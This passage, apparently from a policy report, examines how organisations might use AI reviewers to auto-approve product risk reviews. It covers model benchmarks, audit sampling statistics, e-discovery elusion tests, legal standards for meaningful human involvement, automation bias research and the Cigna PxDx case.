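Experts also disagree with one another. Marino and colleagues had six legal experts rate 120 documents, with three experts scoring each document from 1 to 5 for how likely the system was to comply. Their agreement was 0.651, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Much of the disagreement came from two experts, one consistently harsh and the other lenient. One document about credit scoring received a 1 and two 5s. If an AI reviewer disagrees with a single past decision in a case like that, the difference may only reflect one reviewer's habits.

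A better standard is a fresh decision by several experts who haven't seen the original result or the AI's. They should review the cases where those two results differ and a random sample of the cases where they agree. Sending only the disagreements would save money, but it would make the system look better than it is, because nobody would examine the cases where both missed the same risk. Later incidents can also show that a decision was wrong, but only for projects that launched and caused harm that somebody noticed.

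### How language models have done on similar work

Nobody has published a test of a language model auto-approving a large company's risk reviews. The closest studies cover only parts of the job, and most used models much weaker than current ones.

The study by Zheng and colleagues comes closest to a product review. They gave five models the factual description of each of their 73 government systems and asked for up to ten privacy risks. A sixth model, GPT-5.5, judged whether each answer matched a risk that the agency had recorded. GPT-5.4-mini, told to reason step by step, had the best overall score. It found 42% of the recorded risks, and 44% of the risks it listed matched a recorded one. Submitting the risks from a different agency document would have found about 19%. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B found 47% of the recorded risks, but only 35% of its suggestions matched. Its longer, less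 precise list may be more useful for a first pass that a person will check.

The miss rate varied widely by type of risk. Across all the models, it was 31% for security breaches and unauthorised access, the most common type, and 91% for barriers that stop people from seeing, correcting or challenging the information an agency holds about them.

These figures probably understate how well the best current systems would perform. All five models were small, and the scoring penalized a model for identifying a real danger that an agency had failed to record. Zheng and colleagues conclude that larger models alone won't solve the problem, but they directly compared only models of 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, which is weak evidence about models many times larger.

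Models have done much better at judging a document against a written rule. Of the ten that Marino and colleagues tested in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the experts' median rating on 113 of the 120 documents. Other models were too lenient, which is the more dangerous error when an AI approves documents automatically. o3 mini rated compliance higher than the experts did on 54% of documents and lower on 2%. It still ranked the documents in roughly the right order, so an organisation could have corrected much of its leniency by raising the approval threshold. Asking another lenient model, GPT-4o, to be harsh reduced its bias but made its ratings worse on every other measure.

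That benchmark is easier than a real review in one important way, because any breach by the company was in the document. In the cases a product review is most likely to miss, the danger is missing from the file.

*Comparing Human and LLM Ethical Analyses* (Hey, Walsh and Mustafaraj, 2025) is a small test of open-ended judgement in research ethics. Two ethicists reviewed a proposal to collect YouTube and TikTok videos about children's use of beauty products, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each reviewed it five times. The ethicists raised 12 issues between them but agreed on only three. All ten AI reports included those three, and seven also raised data security, which neither ethicist mentioned.

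One ethicist asked whether the project counted as research on human subjects. None of the AI reports included this question, although the answer determines how much oversight a project gets. Every GPT-4o report mentioned bias in choosing subjects, but none of the Claude reports did, so a sixth Claude report would probably have missed it too. The comparison covered only one proposal and two ethicists, so it is more an illustration than a measurement.

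Two earlier studies of ethics paperwork are now mainly of historical interest. *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review* (Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4 and GPT-4o could extract facts such as risks and benefits from Japanese research documents. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review* tested three AI systems with 32 standard questions about the participant information in six clinical trial applications. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 78% of its answers rated "very good". Both studies tested checking and retrieval, not decisions about whether a trial should go ahead.

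An AI reviewer that runs on fixed rules needs testing just as much. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) examined 12 public tools that tell companies which duties they have under the Act in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*. Only two used AI. The researchers ran six invented products through eight questionnaires and found that the reports often gave a plausible risk label without establishing the facts that would justify it. Coverage of duties on data governance and cybersecurity was patchy, and the researchers warn of a "false sense of compliance".

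The evidence for AI as an assistant is stronger. In *Privy* (2025), privacy experts rated practitioners' assessments much higher when a language model had helped than when the practitioners had used a template. The practitioners found the two versions about equally useful, so staff satisfaction is a poor test of whether an AI has improved the reviews.

### What a clean audit sample proves

If auditors examine a random sample of 300 auto-approved cases after launch and find no misses, there could still be more than a few among all the auto-approved cases.

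If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance that a randomly chosen approval is sound is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* approvals in the sample are sound is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest miss rate that could plausibly produce a clean sample is the one that would do so only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

For small *p*, the solution is very close to *p* = 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the organisation finds no misses in *n* cases, it can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 3/*n*. For 300 cases that limit is 1%, or 270 misses among 27,000 auto-approvals.

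The table applies the rule to those 27,000 approvals, from the year when the system handled 30,000 cases and sent 570 risky ones to people.

| Clean sample | Miss rate could be as high as | Misses among 27,000 | Sensitivity could be as low as | Misses if auditors catch only 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 810 | 41% | 1,157 |
| 300 | 1% | 270 | 68% | 386 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 81 | 88% | 116 |
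| 2,700 | 0.11% | 30 | 95% | 43 |

Picking cases for human review at random would have given a miss rate of 2%, so finding no misses in a sample of 300 shows only that the system does at least twice as well as random selection.

In the example, the system had let 30 risky cases through, and an audit of 300 cases would find none of them about 72% of the time. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the organisation has to examine about 2,700 cases. At $2,000 each, that costs $5.4 million and nearly doubles the 3,000 cases that people were already reviewing. An organisation may reasonably choose a smaller audit, but if that audit finds no misses, it should report the upper limit on missed cases along with the result. If Meta auto-approved 19,440 cases a year, finding no misses in a sample of 300 would still be consistent with up to about 194 misses a year.

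Auditors make mistakes too. If they recognise only 70% of the misses they examine, the limit rises from 3/*n* to 3/(0.7 × *n*), and the organisation needs to audit nearly 3,900 cases instead of 2,700 for the same assurance.

If an audit finds one miss in 300, that suggests about 90 among the 27,000, and the 95% limit rises to about 425. An organisation that has promised to stay below 1% should set the limit it will accept, and decide what happens if an audit exceeds it, before anyone opens the first file. Otherwise, someone will be tempted to reclassify the one miss as a borderline case.

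### Choosing which approvals to audit

A random sample gives every auto-approved case the same chance of selection, so it is the only simple way to estimate the overall miss rate. Medical laboratories use a version of this method when they rescreen some of the cervical slides that a first reader called normal. But random sampling finds few misses for the effort. In the example, 2,000 random audits would find about two.

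A risk-weighted sample takes more cases from the groups where misses seem likely. Suppose again that the 3,000 highest-scoring approvals contain half of the 30 misses, and that the organisation audits 1,000 of those approvals and 1,000 of the other 24,000. On average, it will find five misses in the high-scoring group and about 0.6 in the rest. Together, that is more than twice as many as it would find in a random sample of 2,000.

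The organisation then has to weight the results. The auditors examined a third of the high-scoring group, so each miss there represents three, while each miss in the rest represents 24. Without the weights, the miss rate would look like 0.28% instead of 0.11%. A bigger danger is that the organisation stops auditing low-scoring cases because it never finds anything there. A novel risk may well score very low, so part of the sample must stay random.

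The organisation can measure how many risks auditors catch by hiding seeded cases, which are test cases with known answers, among the real ones. If auditors catch 35 of 50 seeded risks, their estimated catch rate is 70%, which is the figure to use in the formula. With only 50 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 82%. Someone other than the auditors has to write the seeded cases, which should be as incomplete and dull as real files. If the risks are too obvious, the measured catch rate will be too high. After an update to the AI reviewer, the organisation can also submit seeded cases through the ordinary intake form to check that the reviewer still escalates them.

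Even a large random audit can miss a rare type of harm. If 16 of the 30 misses involve grooming, a random sample of 2,700 will include none of those 16 nearly one time in five.

### What litigation has learned about auditing discarded documents

US lawyers have argued about this kind of audit for more than a decade. Before a trial, each side must hand over the documents the other side has properly requested. A large company may have millions to search, so lawyers began using technology-assisted review, in which people label some documents and software predicts which others are relevant.

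In 2012 Judge Andrew Peck issued the first judicial opinion approving the method, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*. He wrote that lawyers no longer had to worry about being the "guinea pig" (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026, *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*). According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the approval depended on a reasonable process, quality control and proportionate cost. Peck issued another ruling, *Rio Tinto v. Vale*, in 2015.

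Lawyers check the software with an elusion test. They take a random sample of the documents the software discarded and count how many were relevant. The relevant share of the sample, called the elusion rate, is the same quantity as an AI reviewer's miss rate. Lawyers use it to estimate recall, their word for sensitivity.

*The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, published by ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, uses a hypothetical example to explain how this can go wrong. People read 1 million of a company's 5 million documents and mark 250,000 as relevant, and the software discards the other 4 million unread. A sample suggests that the discarded documents include 80,000 relevant ones, so recall appears to be 250,000 out of 330,000, or 76%.

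That calculation assumes the people made no mistakes. Further samples show that only 225,000 of the documents they marked relevant were relevant, and that the 750,000 they rejected include another 300,000 relevant documents. The true recall is 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37%. Douglas Forrest, who chose these numbers to make the point vividly, advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests. But real cases show the same problem. In a 2024 study that Forrest cites, elusion tests overstated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points in five instances. In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave reported on a review in which an elusion sample indicated 100% recall. An expert who examined a random sample of the whole collection, without knowing how the process had classified each document, estimated recall at 64%.

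A risk review has the same weakness. In the 30,000-case example, the system auto-approved 30 risky cases, and the human reviewers approved 114 of the 570 it sent them. The process therefore stops 456 of 600 risky cases, or 76%. An audit of the auto-approvals alone would miss the 114 and put the figure at 456 of 486, or 94%. The audit sample should therefore also include cases that people cleared.

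Mixing the two also makes it possible to hide where each case came from. Auditors who know that every case was already judged harmless will tend to expect harmless cases, and Forrest lists this among the reasons elusion tests overstate recall. Auditors should record their own decision before they see the AI reviewer's score, category or explanation. If an AI also filled in the form, the auditors need the design documents, the code and someone on the product team to question.

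Some courts have required the broader kind of sample. In an antitrust case about chicken prices, a 2018 order called for a sample of 500 documents that people had marked relevant, 500 that they had rejected and 2,000 that nobody had read. Courts later required the same design in litigation over sexual assaults on Uber passengers and, in 2025, over insulin prices. In both cases, the defendant had wanted to sample only the discarded documents.

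Generative AI reached the courts more recently. At the end of 2025, no court had given it an endorsement comparable to *Da Silva Moore*, according to Mondaq's *Guardrails Before Greenlights*. *EEOC v. Tesla, Inc*, a November 2025 blog post by TransPerfect Legal, which sells review services, described a proposed protocol in which both sides accepted generative AI as a way to identify relevant documents.

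The most important ruling so far came in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, an antitrust case brought by subscribers. LinkedIn searched its files with 25 sets of keywords, then let a generative AI tool, Relativity aiR, make the final decision on which of the resulting documents were relevant. People checked samples of each type of result. The plaintiffs asked for the estimated elusion rate, the error rate and the number of human checkers, but Judge Laurel Beeler refused their request on 30 June 2026. Toal and colleagues explain that the judge treated the tool as ordinary technology-assisted review. LinkedIn had disclosed what the parties' agreement required, and the plaintiffs had pointed only to the size of the collection, 204,444 documents, rather than to a specific failure. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal Magistrate Judge Treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR Workflow as TAR* notes that the order does not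 bind other courts.

Under the ruling, the other side must show that documents are missing before it can see the figures that might reveal this. In litigation, an opponent may still notice that an email refers to an attachment nobody produced, but a company approving its own product has no such opponent. A compliance team should therefore not read *Schulte* as permission to skip the measurements. DLA Piper still advises companies to measure elusion, precision and recall, even though the court did not make LinkedIn disclose them.

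LinkedIn's keywords also illustrate how an audit of the AI's decisions would miss anything the AI never received. If keywords find only half of the relevant documents and the software finds 70% of those, the whole process finds 35%, as Forrest calculates in a similar example. Sampling after the keyword search can't reveal the documents that the search missed. In a product review, the equivalent is a feature that nobody submitted. To find such features, auditors need to start from a list of what the company released and check that each item has a review.

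### Errors that a larger sample will not find

The 70% catch rate is an average, so auditors may catch nearly every careless use of data and none of the risks that come from, say, a new kind of sensor. If neither the auditors nor the AI reviewer can detect a type of harm, examining all 27,000 approvals would uncover none of it, and the measured miss rate for that harm would be zero. Such a shared gap is quite likely when the auditors wrote the rules that the system applies, or learned the job from the same past cases.

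Using a second AI as the auditor can make the audit less reliable. *LLM-REVal* (2025) simulated academic peer review and found that AI reviewers gave higher scores to papers written by AI, partly because of their style. An AI auditor might similarly overrate a form that another model had written. An organisation can reduce this problem by having outsiders, such as security researchers or people who support stalking victims, audit some of the sample.

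Most audits happen after launch, so a missed risk may already have hurt someone by the time an auditor finds it. For the most serious harms, the organisation could hold a random share of auto-approved launches until a person has examined them. Audits can still miss harms that take years to appear or depend on how people come to use the product. An auditor who read the file on the new valsartan process in 2013 would probably have approved it, because nobody had yet thought to look for NDMA.

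Each year's sample should therefore include some approvals from one or two years earlier, and auditors should read those alongside the complaints, usage figures and changes since then. Continuous software checks like Meta's should catch a safeguard that breaks, but if the original review didn't require one, the first sign of trouble will probably be a complaint.

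## Giving human reviewers the time, information and power to change outcomes

In the 30,000-case example, the AI reviewer let 30 risky cases through, and the human reviewers let through another 114. Sending a case to a person helps only if that person can recognise the risk and has the power to act on it. Several laws now define what someone must do for their involvement to count. These laws have fairly strict rules on authority but very little on time or workload. Researchers have spent decades measuring how people behave when a machine has already given an answer, and their experiments suggest that authority alone isn't enough.

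### Legal tests of meaningful involvement

Most of the definitions come from laws about decisions on individuals, such as refusing someone a loan, so they rarely bind product launch reviews directly. They are still the most developed definitions available, and a regulator judging whether a company's reviewers had a meaningful role might well borrow from them.

Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, with three exceptions. The *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) from the Article 29 Working Party, a body of European data protection authorities, state that a company cannot avoid this rule by having an employee routinely apply the automated result without any actual influence on it. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision,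 and should consider all the relevant data.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted Article 22 in *Case C‑634/21* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit-scoring company involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU ruled that the score is itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that otherwise the applicant couldn't get an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA wouldn't owe her one and the lender generally wouldn't know how the score was calculated.

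The ruling gives no figure for "strongly". It concerned separate companies, so its effect on a score passed between two departments of the same company is uncertain. But its reasoning makes it harder to defend describing an AI reviewer as a mere aid, as Meta did in June 2025, because the label matters less than how often the outcome follows the software's output.

Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025), a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". This definition took effect on 5 February 2026, according to *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026). UK organisations may now make many solely automated decisions if they apply safeguards, so a lack of meaningful human involvement often brings extra duties rather than a ban.

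The British privacy regulator explains the test in draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (ICO, 2026). Consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026, and in October the regulator was still preparing a statutory code on automated decisions (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). Under the draft, a reviewer must meet its criteria in every decision, before the decision takes effect. Ad hoc spot checks are not enough, because the decisions nobody checked had no human involvement. By that standard, auditing a sample of auto-approvals afterwards may be good practice, but it does not make them human decisions.

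The ICO also looked at how employers use software that scores job applicants, and most employers thought their managers made the decisions. In a case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, the software marks candidates red, amber or green, and a manager studies the green ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. In a product review, reviewers would instead study the red files and click through the green ones, and the green approvals would be just as automated.

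California's rules apply to technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decisions. According to the law firm Kegler Brown, a business avoids them if its reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. These requirements make the work likely to fall to fairly senior people, according to the National Law Review.

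Article 14 of the EU's AI Act imposes a duty itself, rather than defining when other duties apply. Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use these systems must ensure that the overseers have the competence, training, authority and "necessary support". These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. A tool that reviews product proposals is not obviously on the high-risk list.

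| Element | EU guidance on Article 22 | UK draft guidance | California | EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | To change the decision | To alter the decision, with discretion | To make or change the decision | To disregard, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system |
| Understanding | Competence to change the decision | Training in the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks | Knowing how to interpret and use the output | Understanding the system's capacities and limits |
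| Information | All the relevant data | The data and factors behind the decision | The output and other relevant information | The output and the means to interpret it |
| Timing | Before the decision takes effect, in the guidelines' mortgage example | Before the decision takes effect, while the person can still change it | While making the decision | While the system is in use |
| Influence | Actual influence on the result | Actual impact on the outcome, in every case | Analysis of the output | Awareness of the tendency to over-rely on the output |
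| Record | The degree and stage of involvement | How the person took part | None in the definition | None in Article 14 or Article 26(2) |

The tests are most similar on authority and differ most on information. A reviewer who read only the AI's summary might satisfy Article 14, but would fall short under the European guidance on Article 22 and probably in California. None sets a minimum time or a maximum caseload, although "necessary support" could cover both. None requires the reviewer to be independent of the people who want a particular answer, because the drafters were thinking of a bank employee with a loan file rather than a privacy specialist dealing with a product team that has a launch date.

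The AI Act is the only one of these texts to name automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. According to *Automation bias in the AI Act*, the Act's focus on providers neglects two causes of the bias, the design of the system and the setting in which people use it. For example, a reviewer with 40 files due by Friday can approve them without reading them, despite knowing about automation bias.

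### What people do beside a machine

In an experiment published by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in 1999, students monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event that the gauges showed, students with the aid responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges clearly contradicted, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

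Wrong AI advice can mislead even experts on cases they would normally judge correctly. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Experience helped a good deal, but the most experienced radiologists still dropped from 82% to 46%.

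The effect also appears with language models. In 2025 Qazi and colleagues reported a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on using AI. Each doctor worked through six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored an average of 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the other half. The trial was small, but its participants had the kind of training that Article 14 relies on.

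A language model can also be persuasive for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues found in 2025 that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length did not improve the answers. This matters for risk reviews because an AI can easily produce a tidy ten-page assessment that gets the project wrong.

Better software may make people less careful. Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 CVs with an algorithm's help. Those given a higher-quality algorithm put in less effort and judged the applications less accurately than those given a poorer one. This is a single experiment, but the result is plausible because checking is tedious and seldom catches an error when the algorithm is nearly always right.

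People also make the opposite mistake of ignoring advice they should have taken. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two did alone. Working together tended to improve results where people were better than the AI and worsen them where the AI was better. An organisation that adds a human reviewer to a very accurate system could therefore end up with more errors. It may still need the reviewer for legal reasons, or because the system's accuracy hasn't been measured on novel risks.

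### Rare risks are easier to miss

Even without an AI's suggestion on the screen, reviewers can miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in simulated luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the bags contained one, 16% when one bag in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything get used to answering "no" and stop searching sooner.

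Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found the same effect in radiologists. They slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 normal ones into a hospital's ordinary workload, where cancer is rare, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same set in a session where half of the images showed cancer, they missed 12%.

Searching an image differs from reading a product file, so these percentages may not carry over. If the effect does, it will affect some reviewers much more than others. In the 30,000-case example, 19% of the cases the system escalates carry a material risk, so the people who handle them find something fairly often. The auditors who check the auto-approvals find a risk in about one file in 900. Their job is more monotonous, but the organisation depends on them to find what the system misses.

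Triage also removes the easy cases that used to give reviewers a sense of what a normal project looks like. If they see only flagged files, they may come to treat the flag itself as the evidence.

### Can people correct a faulty system?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 human oversight policies from around the world in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restricted decisions made without a person, while others required human discretion or meaningful human input. Green argued from the experimental evidence that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. In his view, the policies therefore do harm, because a promise of human oversight makes it easier to adopt a faulty tool and lets the blame fall on the employee who failed to correct it.

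Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that using one is appropriate at all and that the proposed oversight works, with evidence the public can examine. A company could apply this rule to its own risk reviews at modest cost by testing its reviewers on cases where the AI is wrong before relying on them. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that testing is difficult in practice because a checklist takes little effort but may reveal little about whether oversight works, while a proper experiment takes time and has to fit the setting.

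The best evidence against Green's pessimism comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where staff answer calls about suspected child abuse or neglect and decide which to investigate. Since 2016, software has given them a risk score from 1 to 20. For a time, a technical fault fed wrong values into the model, and nobody told staff that some of the scores were wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later calculated the correct scores and found that staff had been less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

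The screeners had some advantages that many reviewers lack. They had heard what the caller said, which the model did not use, and they could look up the family's records themselves. They had also done the job before the software arrived. The study shows that people can notice a machine's errors in real work when they have their own information about the case, although the screeners still followed some wrong scores.

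The two works therefore disagree less than they appear to. Green's argument applies fully to a reviewer who sees only a score and a summary, but it is weaker when the reviewer knows something the system doesn't. An organisation can't tell from the job description which kind of reviewer it has, so it still needs the test Green asks for.

### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

In March 2023, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported in ProPublica how the US health insurer Cigna rejected claims. A system called PxDx compared each test or procedure with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considered it justified. If the patient's diagnosis was not on the list, the system passed the claim to one of the company's doctors, who could sign off rejections in batches without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average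 of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that signing off 50 at a time took ten seconds.

Reviewing 300,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours. At five minutes each, it would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 78 doctors working full-time for the two months. Anyone who knew the number of claims and doctors could have worked out that nobody was reading the files.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple sorting tool that did not use AI and sped up payment for common, inexpensive tests, and that most claims that went through it were paid automatically. It also said the review never denied anyone care because it took place after treatment. These points have some force, and a mismatch between a test and a diagnosis may not need much study. But a patient whose claim was rejected still got a bill, and the rejection carried the name of a doctor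 who had not considered the case.

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023 (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). On 31 March 2025 the judge dismissed some of the claims and let others go ahead. The plaintiffs' insurance plans said a medical director would decide whether care was necessary, and the judge thought that letting an algorithm, PxDx, do most of that work could conflict with that wording. The judge was deciding only whether the complaint made a valid legal case, and did not rule on whether its account of PxDx was accurate.

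Meanwhile, since 1 January 2025, California's Physicians Make Decisions Act has allowed only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, to deny, delay or change care on the grounds that it is not medically necessary. Insurers may use AI in the process, but not to make that decision. The Act specifies who must decide, but Cigna already had doctors signing its rejections. A 2025 Arizona law comes closer to addressing the problem by requiring the medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually, exercise independent medical judgement, and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source.

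Both laws let software approve a claim without a person, because a wrong denial is the error that hurts the patient. In a product risk review, the dangerous error is a wrong approval, so an equivalent law would let software refuse or send back any project but require a person to approve one. Applying that rule to every case would end auto-approval, but a company could apply it only to the harms it considers worst, such as those to children.

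### Designing the reviewer's job

An organisation has several ways to make its reviewers more effective, and each has a cost.

An organisation can have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think first in an experiment with 199 participants. Together, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, though people liked the most effective ones least. The drawback is that people tend to defend an answer once they have written it down. In a 2022 study by Fogliato and colleagues of 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays, those who committed to an answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

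A risk review can avoid much of that problem, because reviewers are listing possible harms as well as choosing an answer. The reviewer writes a list before opening the AI's, and the final assessment starts from both, so no one has to choose between them. This roughly doubles the time spent on finding risks, so it makes most sense for cases that hit a hard trigger.

Reviewers should also have the original material: the design documents, the code or someone who can explain it, and a working version of the product. The Allegheny study is the best argument for this. An AI-written explanation is not a substitute, since Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. However, if the AI saves time by summarising 200 pages, asking reviewers to read all 200 would cancel that saving. A reasonable compromise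 is to let reviewers open anything and require them to check a few important facts at the source, such as who can see a teenager's location.

A minimum time per case is easy to enforce, but reviewers can easily evade it by leaving the file open while they answer email. Limiting the caseload works better. Suppose a proper review takes six hours and the organisation escalates 3,000 cases a year. That requires 18,000 hours of work, or about 11 people working 1,600 hours each. With five people, each case would get less than three hours, whatever the official procedure required. The organisation should do this calculation before it sets the escalation threshold, and repeat it before making staff cuts like Meta's in 2025.

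Reviewers most need the authority to stop a launch, which is also what managers least like to give them. Managers reasonably object that a reviewer who is blamed for missed risks but not for delays will tend to delay everything. An absolute veto isn't necessary, though, because a reviewer could place a hold, with written reasons, that only a senior person outside the product team can lift. That person would have to give a signed answer within a few days. If the deadline passes without an answer, the launch should stay on hold, because otherwise the product team would only have to wait. Meta's earlier process, in which disputes could go as far as the chief executive, had much the same structure.

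The authority to change outcomes is of little use if the product team controls the reviewer's career. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who checked the 737 MAX on the regulator's behalf. They had formal authority, but the manufacturer paid them. Someone outside the product team should therefore decide reviewers' pay, promotion and assignments. However, reviewers who never talk to engineers understand products less well and hear about them late. Reviewers can sit in on early design meetings as long as the team has no say in how the company rates them.

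Seeded cases can measure how well both auditors and the reviewers who see escalated files perform. They also make risks less rare. If auditors read 1,000 auto-approvals that contain about one real miss, adding 50 seeded risks raises the share of risky files from 0.1% to nearly 5%. Airports do something similar by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2007 that short bursts of searching with frequent targets and immediate feedback improved detection when targets became rare again. Staff may resent seeded cases if they feel like a trap, so the organisation should tell staff that the cases exist and use the results to improve the process before using them to judge anyone. It must also ensure that no seeded case can trigger a real launch or a report to a regulator.

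Finally, reviewers can lose skills they no longer use. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so something else may have caused part of the drop. An organisation that automates 90% of its reviews may also struggle to train new experts, since junior staff usually learn on routine cases.

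Regularly examining ordinary files with the AI switched off would help reviewers maintain their skills. Most of these files are harmless, but the organisation already needs people to examine a random sample in full for its audit. If every reviewer takes a share of that sample, the practice requires no extra hours. One day a fortnight is a sensible starting point, though no study has established the right amount.

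### Warning signs and the override rate

Regulators have been asking organisations to monitor their reviewers for some time. In 2019 the British regulator advised them to flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI and cannot show that they have assessed its output, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). Guidance from ADGM, Abu Dhabi's financial centre, recommends analysing how often reviewers accept or reject the output, and why. Review systems already record the data needed for most of the useful measures. The figures in the table are illustrations, not legal limits.

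| Measure | Worrying result | Possible innocent explanation | How to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | No overrides in 1,000 decisions | The AI is almost always right | Seed some wrong recommendations |
| Time per case | A median of 3 minutes for files that take 40 to read | Reviewers already know the product | Check which documents they opened |
| Effect of seeing the AI's answer | Reviewers agree with it 99% of the time when they see it and 85% when they don't | The AI corrected their mistakes | Have other experts decide the cases that changed |
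| Fate of objections | Managers lift nine holds out of ten | Reviewers object to trivial things | Have an outsider read a sample of lifted holds |
| Effect on products | No launch changed or delayed in a quarter | Teams are designing safer products | Compare with complaints and incidents |

The override rate, the share of the AI's recommendations that reviewers reverse, is the easiest to collect and the easiest to misread. It depends on three things:

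- *e*, the share of the AI's recommendations that are wrong
- *d*, the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers reverse
- *f*, the share of correct recommendations that they reverse by mistake

The override rate is then *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*.

Two teams might each handle 1,000 recommendations and never reverse a correct one, so that *f* is zero. The first team's AI makes 20 errors, and the reviewers catch 16. The second team's AI makes 100 errors, and the reviewers also catch 16. Both teams have an override rate of 1.6%, but the first misses four errors and the second misses 84. A low override rate can therefore mean a good system with alert reviewers or a poor system with inattentive ones.

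The organisation can tell the two teams apart by planting wrong recommendations. If it plants 50, the first team should catch about 40 and the second about eight. Dividing each team's ordinary override rate by its catch rate then gives a rough estimate of how often the AI is wrong, which is 2% for the first team (1.6% ÷ 80%) and 10% for the second (1.6% ÷ 16%). The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the planted errors resemble the AI's real ones.

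The number of decisions also affects how much an override rate can show. If the true rate is 1.6%, a reviewer who handles 100 cases has about a 20% chance of overriding none of them, so a month without overrides may be luck. Over 1,000 cases, the chance of no overrides is about one in ten million. A manager who sees that result can be sure that either the AI is much better than the earlier figures suggested or the reviewers have stopped checking.

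A high override rate isn't reassuring in itself, because it may mean that reviewers distrust the system and reverse correct recommendations, or that the AI is so poor that the organisation should withdraw it. Setting a target for the rate would make it useless as a measure, because reviewers who had to overturn 2% of recommendations would find 2% to overturn, probably the least important ones.

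## What automated triage has done in medical screening

An organisation that reviews its own products can only estimate how many risks it missed, but a cancer screening programme can count many of its misses because a cancer that radiologists overlook often grows until a doctor diagnoses it. Doctors call it an interval cancer if a woman is diagnosed after a normal result and before her next scheduled screening, or within two years of her final one.

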